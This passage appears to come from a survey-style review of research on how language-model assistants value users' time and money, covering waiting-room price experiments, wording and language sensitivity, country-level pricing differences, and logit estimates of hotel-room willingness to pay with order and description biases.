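Reasoning also made the boundary between refusing and accepting noisier for all six models, including Llama, whose cut-off had been very sharp, although the curves for GPT-4o and Claude became smoother. The models' choices therefore became more coherent for extreme offers but less repeatable near the threshold. The choices did not obviously move closer to what a user would want, since few people would sell an hour for 55 cents, Mixtral's new price.

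Many current models reason before answering even when they aren't told to, so the one-word results may exaggerate how often they would refuse free money. No published study appears to have repeated the zero-discomfort offers with the reasoning models of 2026. In the study by He and colleagues, the offers to newer models always involved an hour's wait and never more than $25, so the results can't settle the question. Reasoning also doesn't always remove suspicion. In the study by Cesarano and colleagues, MiniMax 2.5, the only agent whose reasoning the researchers could see, reasoned that the gift was a fraud.

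### Separating the explanations

A tester could find out why a model refuses free money by starting with the original waiting prompt, with the wait set to 0 minutes, and changing one part of the offer at a time. One variation would add that the assistant has checked the clinic's booking system and confirmed that the clinic is the payer. Another would give a reason for the payment, for example that the clinic is refunding patients it overcharged last month. A third would replace the odd phrase about waiting 0 minutes with a statement that the user will go in on time whether or not she takes the money.

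If the model refuses because the offer looks like a trick, confirming the payer or giving a reason should make it accept more often, especially when the reward is large. If it refuses because of the odd phrase, rewording the phrase should be enough. If it refuses because a small refund isn't worth the effort, it should refuse mainly small rewards and stop refusing them when the money arrives automatically. If training made it reluctant to accept the shocks, confirming the payer and giving a reason should both fail, but it should accept if the experiment instead involves, say, a sound too quiet to hear.

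Explaining why money is being offered partly restores people's willingness to accept. In another experiment by Vonasch and colleagues, 300 participants imagined that a woman in a park recommended a path with a nice view. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average willingness to take it was 1.56 when she offered no money and −0.56 when she offered $20 without explanation. When she explained that she was on a game show and would win if they took the path, it was 0.70.

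The reason also has to be believable. *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026) described the cookie offer to 292 people, with either a person or a robot claiming to have just eaten with friends. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the claim's plausibility 5.45 for the person and 2.75 for the robot. Those who found it more plausible suspected fewer bad intentions and were more likely to accept. But the study measured plausibility without varying it, so trusting people may have given higher ratings to everything. With a model, a tester can vary plausibility directly by comparing the billing error with a clinic that hands out €1,000 because the weather is nice.

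Adding any sentence might change a model's answer, so the test also needs a prompt with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. Including or omitting each of the three changes gives eight prompts, and the irrelevant sentence makes a ninth. With 20 rewards and 20 repetitions of each, that comes to 3,600 questions per model. At the rates He and colleagues paid, these would cost little more than $2 even for the most expensive model, although a model that writes out long reasoning would cost more.

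The tester should also include some real traps, such as a refund that requires the user's online banking password. Without them, an assistant that accepted every offer of free money would get a perfect score, even though it would be dangerous to let it manage a bank account.

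## How wording, language and user details change the answer

A user may forward the same offer to an assistant in Dutch, describe it in her own words or mention that her appointment is with a doctor. Only some of these differences justify a different decision, so a tester has to identify which ones do before counting a changed answer as a fault.

### Which changes should leave the answer alone

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020), a paper on testing language software, describes two kinds of test. In an invariance test, the tester changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, such as adding a typing error. In a directional expectation test, the output should change in a way the tester states beforehand. For example, the price should rise if the clinic doubles the wait. Neither test requires a known correct answer, so both can be used here even though nobody knows the correct price of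 an hour.

Under the principle of invariance in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986), people should make the same choice under any two descriptions that they would, on reflection, regard as the same problem. In one example, respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of those who read how many patients out of 100 survive each treatment, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the equivalent numbers of deaths. Experienced physicians were just as susceptible to the change in wording as patients.

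A speaker's choice of words can carry information even when the facts are the same. A doctor who gives a surgery's survival rate rather than its death rate may be hinting that she recommends it. *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* therefore proposes a stricter condition for equivalence, that a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between the two wordings. Language models learn from human writing, so they could pick up such hints too.

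By these standards, the changes that researchers have made to the waiting-room question sort roughly as follows:

| Change | Should the price move? |
|---|---|
| One blank space | No |
| Paraphrase | No, if it adds no hint |
| First person instead of third | No, with the same proviso |
| User's gender | No |
| Language of the prompt | Hardly, though it may hint at where the user lives |
| Type of appointment | Possibly |
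| User's country | Disputed |

### An hour's wait in other words

Cedro and colleagues tried ten variations on the basic prompt. One was chain of thought, which lowered the price for every model. The other nine gave these prices for an hour's wait, in euros:

| Version | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x22B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.82 | 5.32 | 7.95 | 11.09 |
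| First person | 1.19 | 0.92 | 4.41 | 2.49 | 2.93 | 6.74 |
| Female user | 0.30 | 0.96 | 2.95 | 6.39 | 5.41 | 8.87 |
| Male user | 0.76 | 0.96 | 2.59 | 6.15 | 8.29 | 8.57 |
| Doctor (GP) | 0.24 | 0.96 | 3.95 | 5.82 | 31.98 | 7.95 |
| Lawyer | 0.10 | 0.96 | 3.36 | 8.90 | 2.10 | 12.60 |
| Hairdresser | 0.10 | 0.96 | 2.11 | 6.88 | 5.70 | 6.51 |
| French | 0.37 | 6.14 | 3.95 | 7.40 | 90.32 | 16.34 |
| Dutch | 0.52 | 1.72 | 2.59 | 10.88 | above 1,000 | 29.99 |
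| Chinese | 0.70 | above 1,000 | 4.26 | 4.76 | above 1,000 | 5.94 |

The first-person version changed the price considerably for every model except Llama. Gemini's price rose from €0.20 to €1.19 and DeepSeek's more than doubled, while GPT-4o's fell from €5.32 to €2.49, and Mixtral's and Claude's also fell. The low prices mostly rose and the high ones fell, which brought the models closer together, so much of their disagreement depends on who seems to be asking. With the basic prompt, Claude's price was 55 times Gemini's, but with the first-person prompt the highest price was only about seven times the lowest.

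The first-person version changes more than the grammar, though. In the basic prompt, the user relies on the assistant to make all her decisions independently, while this version opens with "Hi, can you help me make this decision?", which sounds like a request for advice. Someone who asks about a €3 offer is probably tempted by it, so an assistant might reasonably accept less. That could justify the lower prices, but not a sixfold rise in Gemini's. A cleaner test would keep the original opening and change only "the user" to "I".

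A blank space gives the assistant no information, so Gemini's reversal over a single space at temperature 0 is a clear failure of invariance. The change inside the model may still be very small, because at temperature 0 the model always gives the reply with the higher score. Suppose "Yes" leads by 0.01 and altering the space puts "No" ahead by 0.01. The answer flips, but at temperature 1 the probability of a yes would fall only from 50.25% to 49.75%, which no tester would notice. One case also can't show how often a space changes the answer.

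### The user's gender and the type of appointment

For DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Claude, mentioning either gender moved the price more than switching from one gender to the other. Claude's price fell from €11.09 with no gender mentioned to €8.87 for a woman and €8.57 for a man. Perhaps any added detail would have had the same effect. A tester could check this by mentioning the user's eye colour instead.

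Gemini and Mixtral are the exceptions. Gemini priced a woman's hour at €0.30 and a man's at €0.76, while Mixtral priced them at €5.41 and €8.29. The six models show no common bias against women, since DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Claude all put a slightly higher price on the woman's hour. Even so, Mixtral would accept €7 for a female user's hour and refuse the same amount for a man's.

The type of appointment calls for a directional test, but it is hard to decide which direction to expect. Many people would want more money to postpone a doctor's appointment than a hairdresser's. Gemini, DeepSeek, Mixtral and Claude also have a higher price for the doctor. GPT-4o has a lower one, which might suit a user with a routine check-up and a party that evening.

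Llama's price is €0.96 for every type of appointment. This consistency looks like a strength when only the wording changes, but a weakness when the facts do. A model that ignored most of the prompt would pass every invariance test, so a tester also needs to include changes that should affect the price.

Even when a price changes, the new fact may not be the cause. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) makes this point about people who rate how harmful prompts are. If two prompts make the same request, a large difference in their ratings must come from the wording. But if the requests differ, the difference in ratings may be legitimate, come from the wording, or mean that the raters have no settled opinion.

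A rough way to check whether the models respond to the appointment is to compare its effect with the effect of changes that should not matter. DeepSeek's increase from €1.82 to €3.95 when the appointment was with a doctor is weak evidence of a response to the doctor, because the first-person version raised the price to €4.41 with no doctor involved. Mixtral's €31.98 is better evidence, because its highest price in the basic, first-person and two gender versions was €8.29. GPT-4o's price for the lawyer, €8.90, was also higher than its price in any of those four versions.

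A more thorough study would ask about each type of appointment in several wordings. Four appointments in four wordings make 16 prompts, or about 8,000 answers per model with the same ladder and five runs. The tester could then see whether the doctor's appointment raises the price in all four wordings or only in one.

### French, Dutch and Chinese

Translation had by far the largest effect. Of the 18 prices in French, Dutch and Chinese, 16 were higher than the same model's price in English. Llama's price, which had barely changed across the English versions, rose to €6.14 in French, and in Chinese the model refused even €1,000. Mixtral refused €1,000 in both Dutch and Chinese. GPT-4o, acting for a bilingual user in Brussels, would sell an hour of her time for €9 if she wrote in French, but not if she wrote in Dutch.

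The language might have affected the models' choices by signalling local wages or living costs. Cedro and colleagues found little support for this, and the language with the higher price varies by model. GPT-4o's price is higher in Dutch than in French, while Llama's French price is more than three times its Dutch one. No plausible wage could explain refusing €1,000 for an hour in a waiting room, either.

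A model that refuses at every amount may have misread the offer and never considered the money. A tester could check this by asking the model to restate the offer in Chinese before deciding. The tester could also repeat the experiment with several independent translations, because one translation per language isn't enough to separate the effect of Chinese from the effect of the translator's word choices.

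### Wording and the error bars

To compare two prices, a tester has to allow for the bootstrap variation in both. If their standard deviations are s₁ and s₂, the standard deviation of the difference is

√(s₁² + s₂²)

GPT-4o's price fell by €2.83 when the prompt changed from the basic version to the first person. The price had a standard deviation of €0.30 with the basic prompt and €0.20 in the first person, which gives €0.36 for the difference, so the drop was almost eight standard deviations. The shift was about eight standard deviations for DeepSeek, just over five for Mixtral and Claude, and roughly ten for Gemini. Random sampling by the models would almost never produce shifts that large. The €0.24 difference between GPT-4o's prices for a woman and a man is less than half a standard deviation and could easily be chance.

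The bootstrap figures therefore greatly understate how much an assistant's choices will vary when users phrase requests in their own way. A fairer error bar would include variation from wording. Across the basic, first-person, female and male versions, GPT-4o's price has a standard deviation of €1.79, six times the bootstrap figure. Claude's is €1.78, compared with €0.70 from the bootstrap. These standard deviations are rough, because four versions are a small and arbitrary sample of the ways to ask.

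Some comparisons between models still hold with the wider error bars. Claude's lowest price in the four versions, €6.74, is above GPT-4o's highest, €6.39. But Mixtral ranges from €2.93 to €8.29, which overlaps with Claude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek. A tester who used only the basic prompt would confidently rank Mixtral between GPT-4o and Claude, but a different wording could put it below DeepSeek.

### Evidence that paraphrases matter less

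Other researchers have found that paraphrasing a question has fairly little effect on models' choices. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had models choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. Some prompts contained only the question, while in others the model had to choose as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

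Changing the task significantly altered the choices of Llama 3.3 70B, the same model that Cedro and colleagues tested, in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Paraphrasing did so in only 3 of 30. At the 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce three or more significant results in 30 comparisons about one time in five, so the paraphrases may have had no effect.

Part of the contrast with the waiting-room results may come from the choice of model, since Llama was also the steadiest of Cedro's six in English. The two studies also measure different things. Buchanan and Foster found that presentation changes how strongly a model prefers an option more than which option it prefers, so it changes the choice only when the model is nearly indifferent. A price of inconvenience is the point at which the model is indifferent, so a small effect of wording can change the price without reversing a choice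 between two very different countries.

Trhlik and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they had five models choose between 50 outcomes, from sums of money to saved lives. Changing the task hardly affected the overall ranking, but it did change the exchange rates. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate under one task was about two and a half times the rate under another. Some of this variation may be reasonable, since a writer might fairly pick different examples for Reddit than for a school essay. It is harder to defend in an assistant that values an hour of the user's time differently when managing her calendar than when drafting her emails. Neither waiting-room study varied the assistant's task in this way.

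### The same hour in 193 countries

He and colleagues tested five newer models with offers of $1 to $25. They mainly varied the user's country, covering all 193 UN member states. They asked every question in three wordings, five times each at temperature 0.

Averaged over all five models, the price was $12.20 for European countries and $7.50 for African ones. The other continents fell between $8.70 and $9.30. This table gives each model's average in dollars, with the standard deviation across the three wordings:

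| Model | Africa | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 1.1 ± 0.0 | 6.3 ± 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.3 ± 0.8 | 6.6 ± 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.6 ± 4.1 | 8.8 ± 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 ± 10.0 | 20.7 ± 6.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 16.5 ± 7.5 | 18.5 ± 6.0 |

All five models gave Europe the highest price. Four gave Africa the lowest, while Mistral's lowest was for South America. But for GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku and Mistral, the wording affected the price about as much as the continent did, or more. Mistral's prices for Europe and Africa were $2 apart, and its standard deviation across wordings was at least $6 for both. GLM and DeepSeek kept their prices fairly steady across wordings, and the gap between the continents was several times the effect of the wording.

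Testing only one wording could also have led to the wrong conclusion about equal treatment. GPT-5.4 Mini gave almost the same price everywhere outside Europe with the first wording, but its prices differed clearly between continents with the other two wordings. Mistral's average price for each continent was between $9 and $18 with the first two wordings, but it gave $25 for every country with the third.

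He and colleagues do not explain Mistral's jump. The money is a "reward" in the first two wordings, while in the third the user "will receive" it. The third wording also differs in other ways, so a tester would have to put "reward" back and change nothing else to find out whether that word is responsible.

### What the $25 limit hides

He and colleagues chose the limit after a pilot with ten countries and offers of $20, $30 and $40. Four of the five models mostly accepted at $20, and none accepted more often above $30. That range proved too short for Mistral and Claude Haiku with the third wording. Mistral's $25 for every country may not reflect equal treatment, because the lowest offer it would accept could be far higher for an hour in Norway than for one in Chad. Its shift from the other wordings could also be much larger than the table shows.

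The limit also shrinks the gap between continents. Without the third wording, Mistral's averages would be about $12 for Africa and $15 for Europe, a gap of $3 instead of $2. GLM's average of $1.10 for Africa is close to the $1 minimum, so its real price for many African countries may be a few cents. GLM's European price is nearly six times its African one, and the true ratio could be higher.

In a further pilot, Gemini 3.5 accepted less than $1 for a user in Afghanistan but no less than $23 for one in Switzerland, whichever ladder the researchers used. They replaced it with GPT-5.4 Mini in the final experiment because it used so many reasoning tokens that running it in full would have been much more expensive.

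### Adapting to local wages or treating users unequally

Of the three predictors that He and colleagues tried, average income best explained how the models' prices varied between countries. It accounted for most of the variation for GLM and DeepSeek, 39% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and about a quarter for Claude Haiku and Mistral. The Mistral figure leaves out the third wording, for which its prices did not vary. A survey measure of how patient people in each country are explained less than 30% of the variation for every model.

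A price that follows income can be sensible. Where wages are lower, $5 buys more of what a user needs, and an hour usually costs her less in lost pay. A high price can also hurt her, because it makes the assistant turn down offers she would gladly take. How much a delay matters may also depend on things other than money, since He and colleagues note that some cultures take punctuality more seriously than others.

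On the other hand, the user in the waiting room is free for the day, so she loses no wages wherever she lives, and the hour is probably just as dull. If companies learn that assistants accept less on behalf of people in poorer countries, they can lower their offers there, even to users who would have held out for more. A rich user in a poor country, like the lawyer in Nairobi, loses the most.

The models' prices don't follow national wealth evenly across continents, even if one accepts that they should. He and colleagues fitted a line relating each model's prices to economic output per person, adjusted for local living costs. About half of the countries in Europe and Africa had prices above the line, compared with 28% in Asia and 24% in South America. GLM's and DeepSeek's prices were below the line for every South American country in all three wordings. The line describes each model's own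 pattern and not a correct price, but a South American user could fairly ask why her hour is priced lower than that pattern predicts.

The study by He and colleagues collected no answers from people, so it can't show whether the adaptation matches what people in each country would accept. By the transport economists' yardstick, an hour is worth 25% of the hourly wage in general but 50% in poorer countries. An hour is then worth $5 to someone who earns $20 and $1 to someone who earns $2, a fivefold difference in price for a tenfold difference in wages. An assistant that scaled its price in proportion to wages would therefore price the poorer user's time too low.

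The country is also only a rough guide to what a user would accept, useful mainly when the assistant has no better information. If she has said that she wants $8 for an hour, where she lives does not justify accepting $2 on her behalf.

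## Inferring values from choices between hotel rooms

An assistant booking a hotel usually has to choose among several acceptable rooms, each better than the others in some ways and worse in others. A choice between two fully described rooms is closer to that task than an offer to accept or refuse, such as waiting an hour for €5. The model must also pick one of the rooms, so it can't default to refusing. Researchers can use one set of these choices to infer how much a model will pay for a view, a minibar and the right to cancel, without asking about any of them directly.

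Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested three large models this way in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*. Three of the four authors also wrote *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*. To compare the models' values with people's, the team took its rooms from Masiero, Heo and Pan's (2015) survey of guests at a Hong Kong hotel, reported in *Determining guests' willingness to pay for hotel room attributes*.

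### From choices to dollars

The rooms differ in seven ways. A night costs HK$1,600, HK$2,000, HK$2,400, HK$2,800 or HK$3,200 (HK$1 is about 13 US cents). The room faces the city or the harbour and is on the 10th, 18th or 26th floor. It comes with or without access to the hotel's club, with or without wine and beer in the free minibar, with or without a smartphone for the guest to use, and with or without a refund for cancelling. These options combine to make 480 possible rooms, which Reusens and colleagues randomly split into 240 pairs. For each pair, they asked the model, at temperature 0, to decide for its user and reply with only "A" or "B".

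If a model takes a harbour room at HK$2,400 over an otherwise identical city room at HK$2,000, the view is worth at least HK$400 to it. If it refuses the harbour room at HK$2,800, the view is worth at most HK$800. But in a random pair nearly everything differs at once, so the researchers needed a statistical model to work out how much each attribute contributed. They used a logit model, which gives room j the utility

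U_j = α_j + β₁x_j1 + β₂x_j2 + … + β₇x_j7 + ε_j

Each x is an attribute of the room and each β is the weight on that attribute. The constant α is a bonus for being listed as A or B, whatever the room is like, and ε is a random part. If V is the utility without the random part, the probability of choosing room A is

P(A) = e^(V_A) / (e^(V_A) + e^(V_B))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the waiting-room tests, fitted in the same way, but it now depends on the difference in utility between two rooms.

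Willingness to pay for a view is the extra price that exactly cancels its benefit. The view adds β_view to the utility, and w extra dollars add β_price × w, which is negative because β_price is. The two cancel when w = −β_view / β_price. The researchers had also standardized the attributes, so each weight applies to one standard deviation and has to be converted back. Half of the rooms have a harbour view, coded as 1, and the others have a 0, so the standard deviation is 0.5. For the five equally common prices it is about HK$566. Llama 3.3 70B had a weight of 0.53 on the view and −1.17 on the price, which gives

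WTP = −(0.53 / −1.17) × (565.7 / 0.5) ≈ HK$512

The paper reports HK$511 rather than HK$512 because of rounding. Its printed formula leaves out the minus sign and would give −HK$512, implying that Llama would pay to avoid a harbour view, but the published values have the right sign.

Dividing one weight by another also cancels out how decisively a model chooses, which could otherwise mislead a tester. A decisive model gets large weights on everything and a hesitant one gets small weights, even if both would pay the same for a view. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) used this to separate decisiveness from taste, fitting logit models to the choices of 28 language models among 179 real hotels in New York. More capable models chose more decisively, but capability did not predict how they traded price against quality. At a typical rate of $250 a night, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 for one more point on a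 ten-point review scale, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini $222 and the smallest, GPT-5.4 Nano, $500. Given the same pairs of hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini at $393.

### Three models and 808 hotel guests

With no information about the user, the models in the Hong Kong study had these values, in Hong Kong dollars per night:

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro | Hotel guests |
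|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 241 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 18 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 721 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in minibar | 325 | 304 | 68 | 226 |
| Smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 12 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 378 | 122 |

Every value is positive, so all three models will pay more for improvements and otherwise choose lower prices. Reusens and colleagues also measured how well one set of weights reproduces a model's choices, on a scale where 0 means no better than knowing only how often the model picks each position. The fit was 0.63 for Llama, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newer version they used in their later checks. This fit is better evidence of coherence than a single price for an hour's wait, because 240 choices among varied rooms could conflict in many ways.

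Whether or not the models' choices are coherent, their priorities differ from the guests'. The guests valued the harbour view most, while all three models valued club access most, so if two rooms cost the same, the average guest would book the one with the view and the models would book the one with club access. Llama would also pay HK$1,616 for the right to cancel, more than the price of the cheapest room.

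Reusens and colleagues use the guests' values as a reference for judging the size of the models' values, but do not claim that the guests' values are correct. This caution is warranted because the values are averages from one four-star hotel in spring 2014, and guests differed. For example, first-time visitors would pay 73% more than repeat visitors for alcohol in the minibar, according to Hotel Online. Prices have also risen since then, although adjusting for inflation raises the guests' values only to HK$515 for the club and HK$909 for the view.

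The guests and the models also judged different pairs of rooms. *Asymmetric preference in hotel room choice and implications on revenue management* (Masiero, Pan and Heo, 2016) reports that the guest survey used 12 pairs, designed to give precise estimates, and that each guest judged six of them. The models judged 240 random pairs. The comparison would be fairer if the models judged the guests' 12 pairs, because Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's value of time rose and fell with the prices on offer.

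The hotel's prices may help explain the gap. Hotel Online reports that the hotel charged HK$400 extra for a harbour view, HK$980 for club access and HK$960 for a refundable booking. Eight of the three models' nine values for these features are closer to the hotel's charge than to the guests' valuation. The exception is Gemini's value for the refundable booking. Perhaps the models have learned from price lists and booking sites what such features cost, but much less about what guests think they are worth. If so, an assistant would pay the going rate for a refundable booking even when its user didn't intend to cancel. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers three features at one hotel, and the HK$980 charge covered club facilities that the rooms in the survey didn't include.

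Kireyev found a similar gap in New York. The median model would pay $269 for an extra review point, while the human studies he collected estimated $61 or less. He treats the comparison as a plausibility check because those studies measured different things, such as how review scores affect hotel prices. He suggests that models may value quality highly because they aren't spending their own money. That can't explain the gap in Hong Kong, where the guests also chose between imaginary rooms and so weren't spending their own money either.

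### When a model picks whatever comes first

The logit method failed for the smaller models that Reusens and colleagues tested (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a version of Anthropic's Haiku). Among these models, the researchers found choices that the attributes barely explained, a tendency to choose the first room regardless of its attributes, and a positive weight on price. Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first room. A positive weight on price makes a model appear to prefer higher prices, and the formula then gives every good feature a negative value. A weight close to zero is also a problem because dividing by it produces enormous, meaningless values.

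The researchers left these models out of their results, so the table covers only models whose choices made economic sense. A company that runs its travel assistant on a small, cheap model can't assume that the assistant places a stable value on a view.

Kireyev showed 28 models every pair of hotels in both orders to test for order bias, a tendency to choose by position. Five of the models took the first option between 88% and 100% of the time. A booking site that controlled the order of its listings could determine nearly all of these models' bookings. Raising the temperature to 0.7 didn't help, since four of the five kept the bias and the fifth, Qwen3 0.6B, chose almost at random.

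But Llama 3.2 3B, which always took the first room in Reusens and colleagues' Hong Kong test, passed Kireyev's test and took the first option at most about two-thirds of the time. Kireyev's prompt lists each attribute on its own labelled line, while Reusens and colleagues describe the rooms in sentences. Whether the model is usable may therefore depend on the layout of the prompt.

Larger models have a milder form of the bias, which the constant α measures. When Reusens and colleagues repeated the experiment with the rooms in each pair swapped, the constant for position B was −1.93 for Llama, 0.83 for GPT-4o and −2.89 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If both rooms were identical, Llama would choose the first about 87% of the time and Gemini about 95%, while GPT-4o would choose the second about 70% of the time.

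The constants can be converted into money in the same way as the view. Being listed first offsets a price difference of about HK$660 in Llama's choices and HK$150 in Gemini's, and being listed second offsets about HK$130 in GPT-4o's. Llama's choices therefore give more weight to a room's place in the list than to a harbour view. Gemini's bias looks worse in percentages but costs the user much less, because Gemini weights price so heavily that a modest saving outweighs the bias.

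Reusens and colleagues recommend randomizing the order of the options, which stops a seller from buying the better position. The user still overpays whenever the worse room lands in that position. An assistant could instead ask the model twice, once with each order, and consult the user if the answers differ.

### Swapping, rewording and repricing the rooms

In principle, the constant absorbs the effect of position, so swapping the rooms should leave the other values alone. The value of club access held up fairly well, falling from HK$1,874 to HK$1,529 for Llama and rising from HK$1,349 to HK$1,473 for GPT-4o. The value of the view did not. Llama's fell from HK$511 to HK$193 and GPT-4o's rose from HK$116 to HK$365, so a tester who saw only one order would draw the wrong conclusion about which model cares more about the harbour. (Anyone who recalculates these figures should know that the paper's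 table of weights for the swapped run seems to have Llama's view and floor the wrong way round. The HK$193 follows only from the weight printed for the floor.)

The view is harder to measure because it had little influence on these models' choices. GPT-4o's weight on it was not statistically significant in the first run. With 240 answers per run, the method can identify what most influences a model's choices, but its estimates of small values are unreliable.

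Reusens and colleagues made four more checks with the same kinds of rooms:

- They described the rooms in three other ways, including a terse version and one that addressed the guest as "you". Gemini 3.1 Pro's values moved little and GPT-4o's moved more. Llama's spread widely, and some even turned negative.
- They drew a new random set of pairs. Gemini's values were again similar, except for the floor, and Llama's were again the least stable.
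- They gave the prices in US dollars. Most values stayed in the same range, but GPT-4o's value for club access rose well above its earlier one, and in one run Llama preferred lower floors.
- They ran the original pairs ten times at temperature 0.7. The values were close to those at temperature 0, with the widest spread for Llama and the narrowest for Gemini.

Llama's instability is surprising because its price was steady at €0.96 in the English waiting-room tests. This instability makes it more likely that the €0.96 reflected a narrow feature of those prompts, such as the "0 euros" in every smaller offer, and less likely that Llama has firm values.

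Repeating the same pairs at a higher temperature tests how repeatable a model's answers are, while new pairs test whether the weights also predict choices that weren't used to estimate them. At temperature 0, the answers hardly vary by chance, so the random part of the formula mostly represents influences that the weights leave out. For instance, the minibar might affect a model's choice only when the room is expensive, and the formula has no term for that.

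Kireyev ran a more demanding version of the second test, using weights estimated from pairs to predict what five models would choose from lists of five hotels. The predictions were right 42% to 52% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The weights describe a stable pattern in the models' choices, but they fail to predict about half of the choices from longer lists.

He also varied the format of the prompt for six models. When he changed only the layout, their ranking by willingness to pay stayed much the same, but the dollar amounts changed. Writing out reasoning before the answer lowered the value of a review point for all five models he tested this way, most sharply for Phi-4 Mini, from $1,020 to $147. Reasoning had a similar effect on the waiting-room prices.

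Testing one change at a time can miss effects that appear only when changes are combined. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) describes a more thorough check that applies every combination of six formatting edits to a prompt. This produces 64 versions, and willingness to pay is estimated separately for each. The resulting range of values describes a model like Llama more accurately than a single figure would.

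### How a longer description raises the price

The club had the longest description of any feature, with a note in the prompt that it "includes extra services such as breakfast and evening cocktails served in the panoramic restaurant". When Reusens and colleagues cut this note and mentioned only whether the user had access, Llama's value for the club fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Averaged over both orders, the value fell by nearly half for all three models.

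Part of that drop could be reasonable, because the explanation contains information. A club known to serve breakfast is worth more than one whose benefits are unstated. But the explanation raised Llama's valuation of the club by HK$1,010, while the guests, who knew about the breakfast and cocktails, valued the whole club at only HK$437. The extra words seem to have affected Llama's choices by making the club more prominent as well as by adding information. A tester could separate the two effects by using an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one saying that the club has a door and is open to members.

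The researchers also tried the reverse. They added two sentences about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets over the water to the description of the harbour view. The value of the view almost doubled for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled for GPT-4o and Llama. This test is closer to what a hotel could do, because the flattering text was part of the harbour view's description. In the club test, the explanation appeared in both rooms' descriptions, even when one of them had no club access.

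Suppose a hotel offers a room with club access for HK$2,600, and a rival offers the same room without it for HK$1,600. With the short description, Llama values the club at HK$864 and books the cheaper room. With the long one, it values the club at HK$1,874 and pays the extra HK$1,000. A user with the average guest's tastes would be HK$563 worse off, and the first hotel would gain a booking by adding a clause to its listing, without lying or improving the room.

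Hotels could also have a language model write their descriptions. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested a similar setup in online shopping. They gave GPT-4.1 a screenshot of eight competing products and sales figures, asked it to improve one seller's description, and then let the AI buyers shop again with only that description changed.

Promotional language affects some models more than others. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports tests in which models chose between software tools, one of which was described in marketing language. At the first level of marketing language, OpenAI's o4-mini chose the marketed tool 94% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Claude 58%. At the fourth level, Claude chose it only 29% of the time, so heavy praise can make a model less likely to choose a product. These comparisons between models were exploratory, and choosing software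 is a fairly different task from booking a hotel.

Testers can limit the problem by controlling the text. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), a study of product choices, uses descriptions of competing options that cover the same attributes and differ in length by no more than five words. Before booking, an assistant could similarly reduce every listing to the same short list of facts and compare only those. It would lose some details that matter to the user, such as what the club serves, unless it looked them up for every hotel.

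## Whether different questions give the same value

Reusens and colleagues used 240 choices and a statistical model to work out what a harbour view was worth to a language model. Asking the model for a dollar amount would be quicker, but an assistant can rely on such amounts only if the answers to different questions agree. For example, if a model answers that a user would pay at most $200 for one room and $260 for another, it should also answer that she would be indifferent between them when the second costs $60 more.

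### Software that assumes one utility function

Some decision software already treats a language model's answers as evidence about a single utility function. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for problems where each trial is expensive and the user can't write down a formula for what she wants, such as designing a car's structure or making an office comfortable. She explains her aims in ordinary language, and a language model then labels the result in each pair that she would probably prefer. The software fits a utility function to these labels and uses it to decide what to try next.

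*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) offers two methods for picking from long lists of flights, headphones or exam timetables. In the first, the language model reads the user's description and gives each attribute a weight, such as price or number of stops. The software scores the whole list with those weights, shows the model the top-scoring option and asks it to adjust the weights. In the second, the model picks a favourite from each of several random batches, then a winner from those favourites. Although nobody writes down a utility function here, the winner means little unless the model applies the same ranking in every pick.

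Neither system has the model give dollar values, but both depend on its answers being consistent with each other. The form of the question seems to matter. When Kobalczyk and colleagues had the model score each result from 0 to 1 instead of comparing results in pairs, their system chose worse options. The scores may be inconsistent with the comparisons, or they may just be noisier.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption with questions in dollars. Its seven authors also wrote the LISTEN paper, but they did not run this test on LISTEN or LILO. They point out that the LILO comparison changed several things at once, including how the software fitted the answers and which options it tried next. Dollars make a cleaner test because both kinds of question use the same unit.

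### Two questions about the same rooms

The first kind of question, an item query, describes a room without a price and asks for the most the user would pay for it. The second, an offer-pair query, describes two rooms with their prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. The answer is positive if the second room could cost more and she would still take it, and negative if it would have to be cheaper.

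To connect the two, Ford and colleagues assume that the utility of an offer is the value of the item minus its price:

U(offer) = U(x) − p

Economists call this quasi-linear utility. Suppose the first offer is item x at price p and the second is item y at price q. If r is the price change that makes the user indifferent, then

U(y) − (q + r) = U(x) − p

and so

r = [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

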